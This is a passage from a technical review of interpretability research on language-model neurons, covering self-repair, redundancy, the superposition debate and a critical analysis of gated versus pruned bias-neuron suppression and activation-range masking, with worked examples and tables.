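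There is only indirect evidence on how often recognising and producing harmful text depend on the same neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding neurons' output vectors to the hidden state also steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained steering methods. Neurons can therefore be used both to detect and to change behaviour, but this does not prove that a given neuron does both in normal use.

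Related skills share neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the change in answer. They then took the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most on one task, replaced their activations with those from the other prompt in the pair, and tested the model on every other task. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

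| Domain of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in the domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Stereotypes are probably closest to social reasoning, which covered tasks such as judging whether an event would make someone angry or grateful. If they follow the same pattern, deleting the neurons tied to them would mostly harm the model's understanding of people, and a broad test such as MMLU would largely miss that harm.

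The method may make models look more modular than they are. A neuron that contributes equally to both prompts in a pair gets a low score, so the method tends to leave out neurons that every task needs. Replacing the selected activations with zero or the mean gave similar results, but this did not change which neurons were selected. A developer who uses a cruder selection method could therefore see damage spread further.

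Han and colleagues also tested GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks. It had distinct neurons for language, but not for each of the three kinds of reasoning. Ablation studies on GPT-2, including the one by Bayazit and colleagues, may therefore overstate how widely damage spreads in current models.

### Self-repair

Later layers sometimes compensate for an ablated part of the network, an effect researchers call self-repair. In one mechanism, neurons that normally counteract the ablated part stop doing so. Suppose an early neuron adds 3 to the score of a slur, and a later neuron subtracts 2 whenever the score is that high, leaving a score of 1. Deleting the early neuron removes its contribution of 3, but the later neuron then subtracts nothing, so the final score falls only from 1 to 0.

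Normalisation can have a similar effect. Transformers rescale the hidden state according to its overall size, so removing a large contribution amplifies all the others, including any that also favour the slur.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and it sometimes more than made up for the lost effect. Their evidence is about heads, so the amount of self-repair after deleting a few feed-forward neurons could be quite different.

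Redundancy can also hide the effect of an ablation, even when later layers don't change. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an".

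To test this group, they zeroed nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in those six layers and measured KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's next-token probabilities match the original model's and rises as they differ more.

| Neurons removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest, in layer 14, and one in layer 5 | 0.65 |
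| Those two and one in layer 12 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

A developer who tested these neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. They could make the same mistake with an unwanted behaviour, which persists after its most important neuron is deleted because others compensate, or with useful knowledge, such as the answers that Llama 2 lost only when Liu and colleagues zeroed two groups of units together. Other behaviours have no such backup, and removing a single neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

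Because of self-repair and redundancy, a developer has to suppress more neurons to reduce a behaviour by a given amount. This is equally true of gating and deletion, since a closed gate and a deletion produce the same activations on the same text. But each extra neuron suppressed could also harm the model's performance on harmless text, and a gate limits that harm to the texts on which it closes.

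### How mixed are neurons?

Until recently, most interpretability researchers assumed that most neurons were polysemantic. Anthropic's superposition paper (2022) observed that neurons in large language models rarely seem to match clean concepts. Some of the company's researchers still hold a version of this view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes each neuron's activation as contributing to several features, in ways that depend on context.

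Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the original evidence. Cammarata helped to find some of that evidence, including a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and now thinks the neuron was detecting a shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained versions of the model with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

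Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative half of a neuron's range) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many jobs that seem unrelated developed from the main one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

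Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much.

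Counting neurons' positive and negative poles separately also makes the neurons look safer to delete than they are. If a neuron's positive activations signal insults and its negative ones signal French cooking, each pole represents a single concept, but deleting the neuron to remove the insult signal also removes the cooking signal. Masking only the positive activations, a simple form of gating, would preserve the cooking signal.

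Two studies published in November 2026 support parts of Cammarata's case with different measurements. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the hidden state, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This is good evidence that a neuron's output is usually coherent, but a coherent output can still have unrelated uses. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the model is naming the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is naming the author of the fourth Gospel, so deleting it could weaken both answers.

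*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, traced how neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B interact with other parts of the network. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Few neurons mattered much at any one token. In this mixture-of-experts model, zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts at each token raised the loss by only 2.9%.

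That last result does not carry over well to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Gemma 3, a family without separate experts, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An average neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model is therefore needed at about one token in five, compared with about one in thirteen of the tokens that reached the neuron's expert in the Goodfire experiment. A neuron can have one clear job and still be needed very often, so deleting it may do a lot of damage even if Cammarata is right.

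Together, these measurements make it hard to argue that most neurons combine arbitrary concepts. They are much weaker evidence that deleting a neuron has only one effect, and none of them shows how much the neurons behind toxicity or bias mix concepts.

### Do individual neurons store facts?

If neurons were specialised enough, each might hold a piece of knowledge that a developer could remove on its own. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai et al., 2022) presented an influential version of this idea. The knowledge-neuron thesis, as critics later called it, is that feed-forward blocks store facts in particular neurons or weights, and that editing these can erase or change a fact.

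Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that the thesis is at best an oversimplification. They showed that the methods used to edit facts in a model can also change its grammar. If a method finds "knowledge neurons" for grammatical agreement as readily as for capital cities, finding them doesn't show that they store facts. The researchers argued that feed-forward weights hold complex patterns that contribute to factual answers but are not knowledge by themselves.

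Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. The "John" neuron fits this finding because it supplies a word that several facts need but stores none of them. Deleting such neurons weakens a part that many facts share, which would explain why Liu and colleagues damaged a model's knowledge of mothers when they zeroed the units for fathers.

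### What each view predicts for gating

The two views of neurons lead to different predictions about how much damage a gate can avoid. Let u be the share of harmless texts on which a neuron does useful work, and d the average damage from suppressing it on those texts. Deleting the neuron causes average damage of u × d per harmless text. If the detector raises a false alarm on a share f of the texts where the neuron is useful, a gate that closes fully causes f × u × d and avoids (1 − f) × u × d. The formula ignores interactions between neurons.

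If superposition is common, the neuron has many other uses, so u, the share of harmless texts that need it, is large. Those uses look nothing like the unwanted behaviour, so f, the detector's false alarm rate on those texts, should be small. Suppose an insult neuron is also needed on 10% of harmless texts, such as those about tax, and the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of the texts that need it. Out of 1,000 harmless texts, deleting the neuron would impair the model on 100, while gating it would impair the model on 1.

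If neurons are clean, the insult neuron is needed only on harmless texts that discuss insults, perhaps 1% of the total. These are also the texts that a detector is most likely to mistake for real insults. Out of 1,000 harmless texts, deletion damages all 10 that discuss insults, while gating damages 3 if the detector wrongly flags 30% of them. Gating therefore has less advantage when neurons are clean, because deletion does less harm and the texts that need the neuron are harder to classify correctly.

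These invented figures describe typical neurons, and a developer may select unusual ones. Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that were among the most important in their layer on more than a fifth of prompts. Deleting even one of these could cause widespread damage, even if the other deleted neurons were clean. The losses measured so far fit either view. Lazaridis and colleagues' edit to a small Gemma model was nearly harmless, as would be expected if neurons are clean. The damage to Llama-3.1-8B in the truthfulness experiment could come from superposition, but also from poor selection or from using zero as the replacement.

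It is also unclear how many behaviours a developer could isolate in a small set of neurons. Shilov and colleagues found a group of at most 128 neurons that could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Most of these groups handled common phrases or formatting, or suppressed particular words. They examined only the last token of each prompt, so they may have missed many other groups. If bias is spread over far more neurons than these behaviours are, deleting those neurons would put more knowledge at risk, and gating them instead could preserve more.

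## How does a system with gated neurons work, and did it keep more knowledge?

Nadeem and colleagues built a gated system, Dynamic Neuron Suppression, and compared it with deleting the neurons, which they call static pruning. The gated model scored 0.93 for knowledge retention and the pruned model 0.61. For faithfulness, they scored 0.88 and 0.60. Nadeem and colleagues published the work in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a companion volume to a leading computational linguistics conference.

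These large differences favour gating. However, the paper's gate formula would not restore the neurons when bias is absent. The comparison also can't show whether the gate helped because it was conditional or only because it was gentler than deletion.

### The argument for restoring bias neurons

The argument for gating is that a neuron that amplifies bias after one dialogue history may be useful after another, for example by carrying facts or helping the model correct a stereotype. This argument covers two of the causes of side effects already discussed: neurons that serve several concepts, and knowledge that biased and legitimate answers share.

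Nadeem and colleagues also argue that bias appears in only some turns of a conversation. A model may answer a neutral question about a demographic group in a balanced way, then produce a stereotype three turns later when the user asks a provocative question about "them", because the earlier turns have primed it. If bias appears in two turns out of ten, deleting a neuron also removes it from the other eight, where its removal has no benefit.

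Some evidence suggests that bias depends on context. The researchers gave several models the Political Compass Test, which places answers on two axes from −10 to 10, in five languages spoken in Pakistan. On one axis, Mistral scored 2.5 in Urdu and −1.0 in Punjabi. That difference is small for the scale, and because the test measures only the model's output, it doesn't show that the neurons behind a biased answer are also useful in harmless ones.

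A direct test would zero the chosen neurons on neutral dialogues only and compare the damage with the effect of zeroing the same number of random neurons. The paper doesn't report this test, but it describes what happened when the researchers zeroed the chosen neurons unconditionally. The model's answers became shorter, less specific and more often off-topic, even for neutral inputs. That fits the argument, but it would also happen if the method had selected some neurons that the model needs for everything.

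### From a biased reply to a mask

The system has four stages. In the first, other language models judge each reply for bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, is the main judge, and Anthropic's Claude is an auxiliary one. A weighted average of their judgments gives a bias score S between 0 and 1 for each turn.

Two people labelled 20% of the samples as a check. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was between 0.70 and 0.79 on the six types of conversation and between 0.83 and 0.98 on the political statements. The automatic scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the benchmarks' own measures of bias. The automatic judges therefore tend to rank replies correctly, but they will get a fair number of individual replies wrong.

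The second stage looks for the neurons responsible. It uses integrated gradients, which raises a neuron's activation in small steps from a reference value, such as zero, to its actual value and adds up how strongly a target quantity responds along the way. This gives one number per neuron for each token, and the researchers combine these numbers in three steps:

1. For each prompt, they keep the neuron's highest score on any token.
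2. They average over prompts, giving more weight to prompts where the model assigned its answer a high probability.
3. They average over paraphrases of the instruction.

Suppose a neuron scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 on the three tokens of one prompt. Its score for that prompt is the highest of these, 0.7. On a second prompt its highest score is 0.3. If the model gave its answers to the two prompts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the prompts get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the neuron's weighted average is 0.6. If its weighted average is 0.4 under a paraphrased instruction, its final score is the mean of the two averages, 0.5.

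The weighting also accounts for both influence from the current turn and influence carried over from earlier turns. The researchers mostly mask carry-over neurons in the last 40% of the layers, where they expect the model to represent meaning and dialogue history.

This stage has two problems. Integrated gradients needs a target that changes smoothly with the activations, and the score GPT-3.5 assigns to a finished reply doesn't. The researchers must have used a stand-in, most likely the probability of a biased answer, so the neurons they found are the ones that affect the stand-in. They also rank neurons by the absolute size of the attribution. A neuron that strongly *reduces* bias has a large negative attribution, so it can rank as high as one that causes bias, and masking the neuron that reduces bias would make the model more biased.

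The third stage produces a memory score, C, meant to measure whether bias persists through the conversation. In the main text, Nadeem and colleagues estimate it by asking the model pairs of affirmative and negative questions. In the appendix, they instead compare the bias neurons' activations in earlier and later turns, and flag neurons that become active again after the system has suppressed them.

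Under the second definition, activations can be consistent whether a conversation stays neutral or stays biased. A memory score based only on cosine similarity, a common measure that ignores overall size, would treat the two conversations the same. For example, if two bias neurons both have activations of 0.1 throughout a dialogue, their cosine similarity score is 1. The score is also 1 if both activations stay at 5.

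The fourth stage turns S and C into a mask. During the reply, the system multiplies the chosen neurons' activations by a factor that is supposed to fall when bias appears and rise again afterwards.

### The printed gate never opens fully

The formula in the paper for this factor is

g = σ(1.0 × S + 0.8 × C),

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into exactly 0.5.

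If there is no bias and no memory of it, S and C are both 0 and the factor is 0.5, so the gate halves the neurons' activations even on harmless text. If both scores are at their maximum of 1 (assuming C, like S, runs from 0 to 1), the factor rises to 0.86. The formula therefore suppresses the neurons most when there is no bias and least when bias is strongest, the reverse of what the researchers intended.

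If g is the strength of the suppression, so that the system multiplies activations by 1 − g, then the factor changes in the right direction, falling from 0.5 without bias to 0.14 with maximum bias. But the neurons still never operate at more than half their original strength. Making both weights in the formula negative has exactly the same effect, because 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z).

The formula lacks a threshold. One possible repair is

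m = 1 − σ(10 × (S + 0.8 × C − 0.9)).

The halfway point of the combined score is 0.9, and the factor of 10 makes the gate close quickly once the score passes that point. Both numbers are invented for this example, and a developer would have to tune them. The table shows what each version multiplies a bias neuron's activation by.

| S | C | As printed | Reversed (1 − g) | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
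| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Even the repaired gate is slightly closed on harmless text, at 0.9999. To reproduce the original model's output exactly, the system has to leave the neurons unchanged whenever the combined score is below a fixed value.

In the appendix, Nadeem and colleagues describe a very similar gate, in which masking starts only when the combined signal exceeds preset thresholds, grows with the severity and persistence of the bias, and weakens or switches off as the bias subsides. Bias neurons get a factor near 0 and all others a factor of 1. The researchers also suppress the most influential neurons more strongly than the rest, which the printed formula can't do because it gives every neuron the same factor in a given turn. They say the thresholds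 adjust from turn to turn but don't give their values.

The results suggest that the experiments used something closer to the appendix version. On one set of dialogues, gating cut Mistral's rate of biased replies from 35.8% to 8.5%, while pruning cut it only to 25.5%. A gate that leaves neurons at 50% to 86% of their strength would be unlikely to remove so much more bias than zeroing them. The code could show which version was run, but the repository named in the paper was not publicly accessible in early December 2026.

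### Neurons or output coordinates?

The paper is also inconsistent about what the gate scales. In words, the target is single feed-forward neurons, each identified by its layer and its position in the inner part of the block. But the equation in the appendix is

h_next = h + g * FFN(h),

where h is the hidden state and FFN(h) is the finished output of the feed-forward block. By that point, the block has already added up the contributions of all its neurons. The gate in this equation scales coordinates of the sum.

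In the opening toy model, zeroing a coordinate also removed what the other neurons wrote to it. In Mistral 7B, each layer has 14,336 feed-forward neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates, so each neuron can't have its own coordinate.

The difference matters for knowledge loss because most of the critical units whose removal made models collapse in Qin and colleagues' experiments were output coordinates of this kind. If the software follows the equation, closing a gate on these coordinates could do far more damage than closing one on inner neurons. The static pruning used for comparison could also do more damage if it acts on the same units, which would make the gate look better than it is.

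### When does the gate get its scores?

S measures bias in a finished reply, so it can't control that reply as it is being written. A developer could use the score from the previous turn, but the first biased reply would still get through. Or the model could write a draft, have it judged, and rewrite it with the mask on if it is biased, which would roughly double the work for that reply.

Nadeem and colleagues explain in the appendix that the judges work only before deployment. They use the judges' scores to choose neurons and to calculate masks and activation thresholds, which they store. When a user talks to the model, the system applies the stored masks according to "the dialogue context and memory state".

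That makes the system faster, but the gate then has no live value for S. If it used a stored average, such as 0.5, only C could change the printed gate's factor, which would stay between 0.62 and 0.79 whatever happened in the conversation. In principle, the stored activation thresholds could replace the judge, and the gate would close when the bias neurons became unusually active. But the activations would then be the detector, and the 0.74 correlation between the judge and the benchmarks doesn't measure how often that detector is wrong.

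A gate that restores the model's capacity therefore needs a signal available before or during the reply, a threshold below which it changes nothing, and a mask on the inner neurons. It must also detect when the bias has gone, which is difficult if the system measures bias in its own suppressed output, because the closed gate keeps the scores low. The system may then reopen the gate, let the bias return and close it again. The memory score could prevent this by keeping the gate partly closed for several turns, but it would also increase suppression in harmless turns.

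### Runtime cost

Nadeem and colleagues put the added time at about 1.3 milliseconds per turn, on top of 28.1 milliseconds for an ordinary forward pass, on Nvidia A100 chips. They timed 565 turns across 113 dialogues.

| Step | Total time | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward pass | 15.9 s | 28.1 ms |
| Finding the neurons | 79.4 s | 141 ms |
| Memory probes | About 75 s | 133 ms |
| Calculating the gate | 0.09 s | 0.16 ms |
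| Applying the mask | 0.056 s | 0.10 ms |

The last column, which divides each total by 565, shows that gating and masking together take only about 0.26 milliseconds per turn and 1.3 milliseconds per dialogue. The gate itself takes almost no time.

However, the low figure leaves out the probes that measure C. If the system runs them in every turn, they take nearly five times as long as a forward pass. Finding the neurons afresh each turn, which one passage in the appendix implies, would bring the total to almost ten times as long as a forward pass. Even this might be acceptable, because a model needs a forward pass for each token it writes. At 28 milliseconds per pass, a 200-token reply takes more than five seconds, and the extra steps would add about 0.27 seconds. Calling an outside judge during the conversation would add more time, which these timings don't include.

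### What the knowledge scores measure

The retention score uses the same formula as DeepEval, so it mostly measures how well a model remembers what the user has said. In a five-turn dialogue, the length used for the timings, a score of 0.61 means the pruned model forgot something in about two of its five replies, and a score of 0.93 means one such reply in every three dialogues.

That is a large practical difference for a chatbot, and it supports part of the argument for gating. Deleting neurons that help carry information between turns could well damage this kind of memory. But the score is weak evidence about the facts stored in the model's weights.

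The faithfulness score has a similar limitation. DeepEval defines it as the share of a reply's claims that are truthful according to reference documents supplied with the question. Nadeem and colleagues use the same ratio, but their benchmarks test bias and don't depend on retrieved documents, so the reference may have been the dialogue or the judge's own knowledge. Using the judge's knowledge would come closer to measuring stored knowledge, though gaps in it would limit the score.

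One of the paper's examples shows how a gated model can lose accuracy without losing points for retention. The original model said that older people might be more vulnerable to physical decline, including dental problems. With the mask on, it said that health in later life depends more on care and lifestyle than on age. The second answer sounds less stereotyped but is less accurate, since age is a major risk factor for many diseases. A test of medical knowledge might mark it wrong, but a retention judge would not, because the reply shows no sign that the model forgot anything the user said.

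In another example, the masked model writes an ungrammatical sentence describing "an eye for an eye" as a restorative approach in modern contexts. The phrase is about retribution, which is almost the opposite. Other changes are clear improvements, as when the claim that women are naturally better caregivers than men becomes a statement that caregiving ability varies between individuals. These few examples can't establish how often either kind of change occurs, but they show that facts about age, gender and religion need to be checked separately from bias.

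The researchers give no confidence intervals for the retention and faithfulness scores, but this matters little for the main contrast. Even if they had scored only 113 dialogues and counted each as a single observation, a score of 0.61 would have a margin of error of about nine points, far less than the 32-point gap. Intervals would matter more for smaller differences between versions of the system.

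The pruned model's low score is surprising. *Fairness Pruning* (2026), a study of bias in a newer type of feed-forward block, reports that zeroing 40 neurons linked to demographic bias preserved 99.49% of general capability. General capability is a different measure from memory within a dialogue, so the two results could both be right. But it is also possible that Nadeem and colleagues compared their gate with an unusually damaging form of deletion.

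### Did gating also suppress the bias?

The retention scores mean little without the bias scores. To measure bias, Nadeem and colleagues tested two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and DeepSeek-Chat 7B, on FairMT-Bench, a set of 10,000 conversations designed to draw out bias over several turns. The table shows the percentage of replies that the judges considered biased.

| Type of conversation | Mistral, original | Pruned | Gated | DeepSeek, original | Pruned | Gated |
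|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphora ellipsis (later turns refer back to a group) | 42.1 | 37.0 | 21.1 | 34.2 | 26.3 | 10.7 |
| Scattered questions | 57.1 | 43.4 | 32.7 | 45.3 | 32.6 | 24.9 |
| Jailbreak tips | 22.5 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 25.0 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Misinformation | 38.2 | 32.1 | 27.3 | 45.1 | 39.7 | 19.9 |
| Negative feedback | 67.0 | 35.8 | 19.1 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 22.3 |
| Fixed format | 35.8 | 25.5 | 8.5 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
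| Average | 43.8 | 32.6 | 23.0 | 36.5 | 29.5 | 20.5 |

Gating reduced bias about twice as much as pruning on average. It lowered the rate by 21 percentage points in Mistral and 16 in DeepSeek, while pruning lowered it by 11 and 7. Gating also did better on the Political Compass statements. In DeepSeek, the average over six languages was 18% with gating and 33% with pruning, although in one language the two were nearly equal, at 11.2% and 12.5%.

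Gating lowered bias in all but two cases in the table, although the researchers write that it did so on every type of task. It raised Mistral's bias on jailbreak tips, where users try to talk the model out of its safety rules, from 22.5% to 29.4%, and DeepSeek's on fixed-format questions from 26.1% to 29.1%. In both cases, the 95% confidence intervals of the gated and original models don't overlap, and the pruned model showed less bias than either.

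On jailbreak tips, prompting Mistral to be fair, filtering its output and steering its hidden state also increased its bias, to between 34% and 43%. Only pruning avoided an increase. This may be because the other methods interfered with the neurons that make the model refuse, and ranking neurons by absolute attribution could have the same effect. On conversations containing misinformation, prompting alone, a much simpler method, reduced Mistral's bias to 20.9%, compared with 27.3% for gating.

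These scores may overstate how well the methods that act on neurons perform. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude supply the scores used to choose the neurons, and they also help judge the final replies, along with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. If the judges miss a kind of bias, such as bias expressed in polite language, the neuron search won't target it and the evaluation won't detect it. Prompting doesn't depend on the judges' scores, so it gets no such advantage.

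### Which method suppressed bias most?

In the main results, gating beat pruning on ten of the twelve FairMT-Bench scores and on all six of DeepSeek's political scores. But in the text about their ablation experiments, Nadeem and colleagues write that zeroing the selected neurons unconditionally, as pruning does, gives "the largest immediate bias drop".

The two statements could both be true. "Immediate" might mean the first turn, before bias builds up. The statements might also refer to different kinds of pruning. In the main text, the researchers take their pruning baseline from earlier work on eliminating bias neurons, while in the appendix they describe a fixed mask on the top neurons in their own ranking. The two methods may not prune the same neurons, or the same number of them.

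The comparison depends on which model was more biased. If the pruned model that scored 0.61 for retention was more biased than the gated model, gating was better on both counts and the two don't need to be matched for bias. If the pruned model was less biased, it may have lost more knowledge because it suppressed more. It would then be fairer to prune fewer neurons, until the two models had equal bias scores.

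The paper's own data suggest that deleting a small number of neurons would be enough to reduce bias. In a neuron ablation experiment, the reduction in bias peaked at 0.439 with 25 neurons and stayed about level with more. Deleting more than 25 would have risked the model's knowledge with no clear further reduction in bias.

In the same experiment, ablating 100 random neurons reduced bias by about 0.23, more than half as much as ablating the best chosen set. The researchers call this marginal, but it is oddly large for 0.02% of Mistral 7B's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons. Qin and colleagues found that deleting ten random neurons from a much smaller model barely affected its predictions. Random ablation might have damaged the replies so much that they contained less that could be called biased, or the ablated units might be output coordinates instead of neurons. Either explanation would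 weaken the case that the chosen neurons are specific to bias. The result would be less strange if the random sample came from a narrow pool, such as neurons in the later layers.

### Conditional or only gentler?

Unlike static pruning, the full system is both conditional and graded, so the gap between 0.61 and 0.93 can't be attributed to the conditional part alone.

There is good reason to think the system kept knowledge partly because it weakened neurons rather than deleting them. In Qin and colleagues' dampening test, the two large models still performed well with their critical units at half strength, but not with those units set to zero. If the software did use the printed formula, the neurons would always keep at least half their strength. The model might then retain most of its knowledge even if the gate never responded correctly to bias.

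Nadeem and colleagues came close to separating the two effects by testing an intermediate version that had no memory probe and applied a fixed mask in every turn. This version worked poorly when the topic changed. Its answers became less relevant, it refused more often when a prompt mixed acceptable and unacceptable material, and bias rebounded later in the dialogue. They conclude that the mask needs refreshing as the conversation goes on.

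That is some evidence that conditionality helps, because a fixed mask failed in the kind of situation where a conditional one should help. The evidence would be much stronger if the fixed mask had the same average strength as the gate. Suppose the gate leaves the chosen neurons untouched in eight turns out of ten and reduces them to a tenth of their strength in the other two, for an average factor of 0.82. A permanent mask of 0.82 needs no judge or memory probe, and it removes just as much activation overall if the neurons are equally active in every turn. If the gated model still remembered more at the same level of bias, the advantage would have to come from reducing the neurons at the right times.

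An even simpler control would be to shuffle the gate's decisions. The researchers could record when the gate closed in one dialogue and replay that pattern in another, so that the neurons were suppressed as often and as strongly but at the wrong turns. If the gate does detect bias, it should then lose much of its advantage in suppressing bias. If the bias and retention scores hardly changed, the detector would contribute very little, and a developer could replace the system with mild, random dampening.

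## Can a neuron's own activation decide when it is suppressed?

It is unclear what signal would control Nadeem and colleagues' gate after deployment. One candidate is the neuron's own activation, which is always available while the model is writing and takes almost no computation to check. If a neuron takes one range of values on an unwanted concept and different values on everything else, a developer could suppress it only inside that range. Haider and colleagues tested this with a method called NeuronLens. They compared range-based suppression with full masking of the same neurons and set suppressed values to zero in both cases, so the methods differed only in when they suppressed a neuron.

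### Activation ranges

The neurons in NeuronLens are hidden-state coordinates. Haider and colleagues recorded these coordinates' values in one late layer while a model processed labelled texts, such as news stories about world affairs, sport, business or technology. For each topic, each coordinate's values formed a roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In Llama-3.2-3B, between 91% and nearly 100% of coordinates passed a test for this shape, depending on the dataset. The test was lenient, because a coordinate could pass even if its cumulative distribution differed from a Gaussian by up to 10 percentage points.

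For each coordinate, NeuronLens calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its values on the target topic. The range for that topic runs from

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ,

which covers 98.8% of a Gaussian. When the model runs, NeuronLens sets the coordinate to zero if its value is inside the range and leaves it alone otherwise.

Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on business news. Its range is then 1.0 to 3.0.

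| Text | Original value | Full masking | Range masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sport | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Technology | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Another business story | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

Range masking preserves the neuron's value on the sports story, where full masking would erase it. But it wrongly suppresses the neuron on the technology story and fails to suppress it on the second business story.

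Topics also overlap in real coordinates. The researchers examined texts from the middle and both ends of the range that business news occupies on one Llama coordinate. Stories near the middle were about takeovers and earnings. Those near the top tended to be about software and computer chips, and those near the bottom mixed business with world affairs.

### Changing only the condition

In the main experiment, the researchers chose the coordinates with the largest average absolute value on the target topic. They selected 30% of the layer's coordinates in Llama-3.2-3B (about 920 of 3,072) and 50% in GPT-2 and BERT. They then measured how well each model could still classify texts on the target topic and on the other topics.

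The table shows the results for Llama on news stories (AG-News), short messages expressing one of six emotions (Emotions) and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBPedia-14). Before masking, Llama's accuracy was 100% on AG-News and DBPedia-14, because the researchers kept only texts it had classified correctly, and about 82% on Emotions. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.0, and its MMLU score was 0.53.

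| Dataset | Mask | Fall on target (points) | Fall on other topics (points) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | Full | 93.4 | 66.0 | 12.8 | 0.510 |
| AG-News | Range | 93.5 | 48.4 | 8.0 | 0.533 |
| Emotions | Full | 79.5 | 69.6 | 11.6 | 0.526 |
| Emotions | Range | 79.7 | 59.4 | 8.1 | 0.526 |
| DBPedia-14 | Full | 99.2 | 91.2 | 12.2 | 0.507 |
| DBPedia-14 | Range | 98.6 | 66.3 | 7.9 | 0.535 |

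The two masks suppressed the target almost equally, so comparing them is close to the fair comparison that Nadeem and colleagues' study lacked. Adding the activation condition removed about 80% of the rise in perplexity and reduced the damage to other topics on every dataset.

The MMLU results are less convincing. In the topic-by-topic results, every change in MMLU is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests that each run used only 200 of the test's roughly 14,000 questions. A score near 53% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Testing both masks on the same questions would reduce the noise, but a gap of two or three points is still weak evidence.

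The two masks may also look equally strong partly because of how the effect was measured. Both drove accuracy on the target close to zero in two of the three datasets, which left little room for a stronger mask to show a larger effect. Fully masking far fewer coordinates might have removed the target just as well and done less harm. In GPT-2, masking fewer coordinates reduced the range gate's advantage. With 20% of the last layer masked, accuracy on the other emotions fell by an average of 6.0 points under full masking and 4.5 under range masking, compared with 12.0 and 7.6 points in the main experiment, which masked 50%. The case for gating is therefore weaker when a behaviour depends on only a few neurons.

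### Why other topics still suffered

Removing one DBPedia topic with range masking left Llama's accuracy on the other 13 topics at about 34%. Full masking left it at 9%, close to the 7% expected from guessing. Range masking did better, but 34% would still be unacceptable in a product.

Choosing coordinates by their average size is part of the problem, because it favours those that are large on every topic. In GPT-2, positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60% of their top coordinates, so a mask for one sentiment mostly covered coordinates that were also important for the other.

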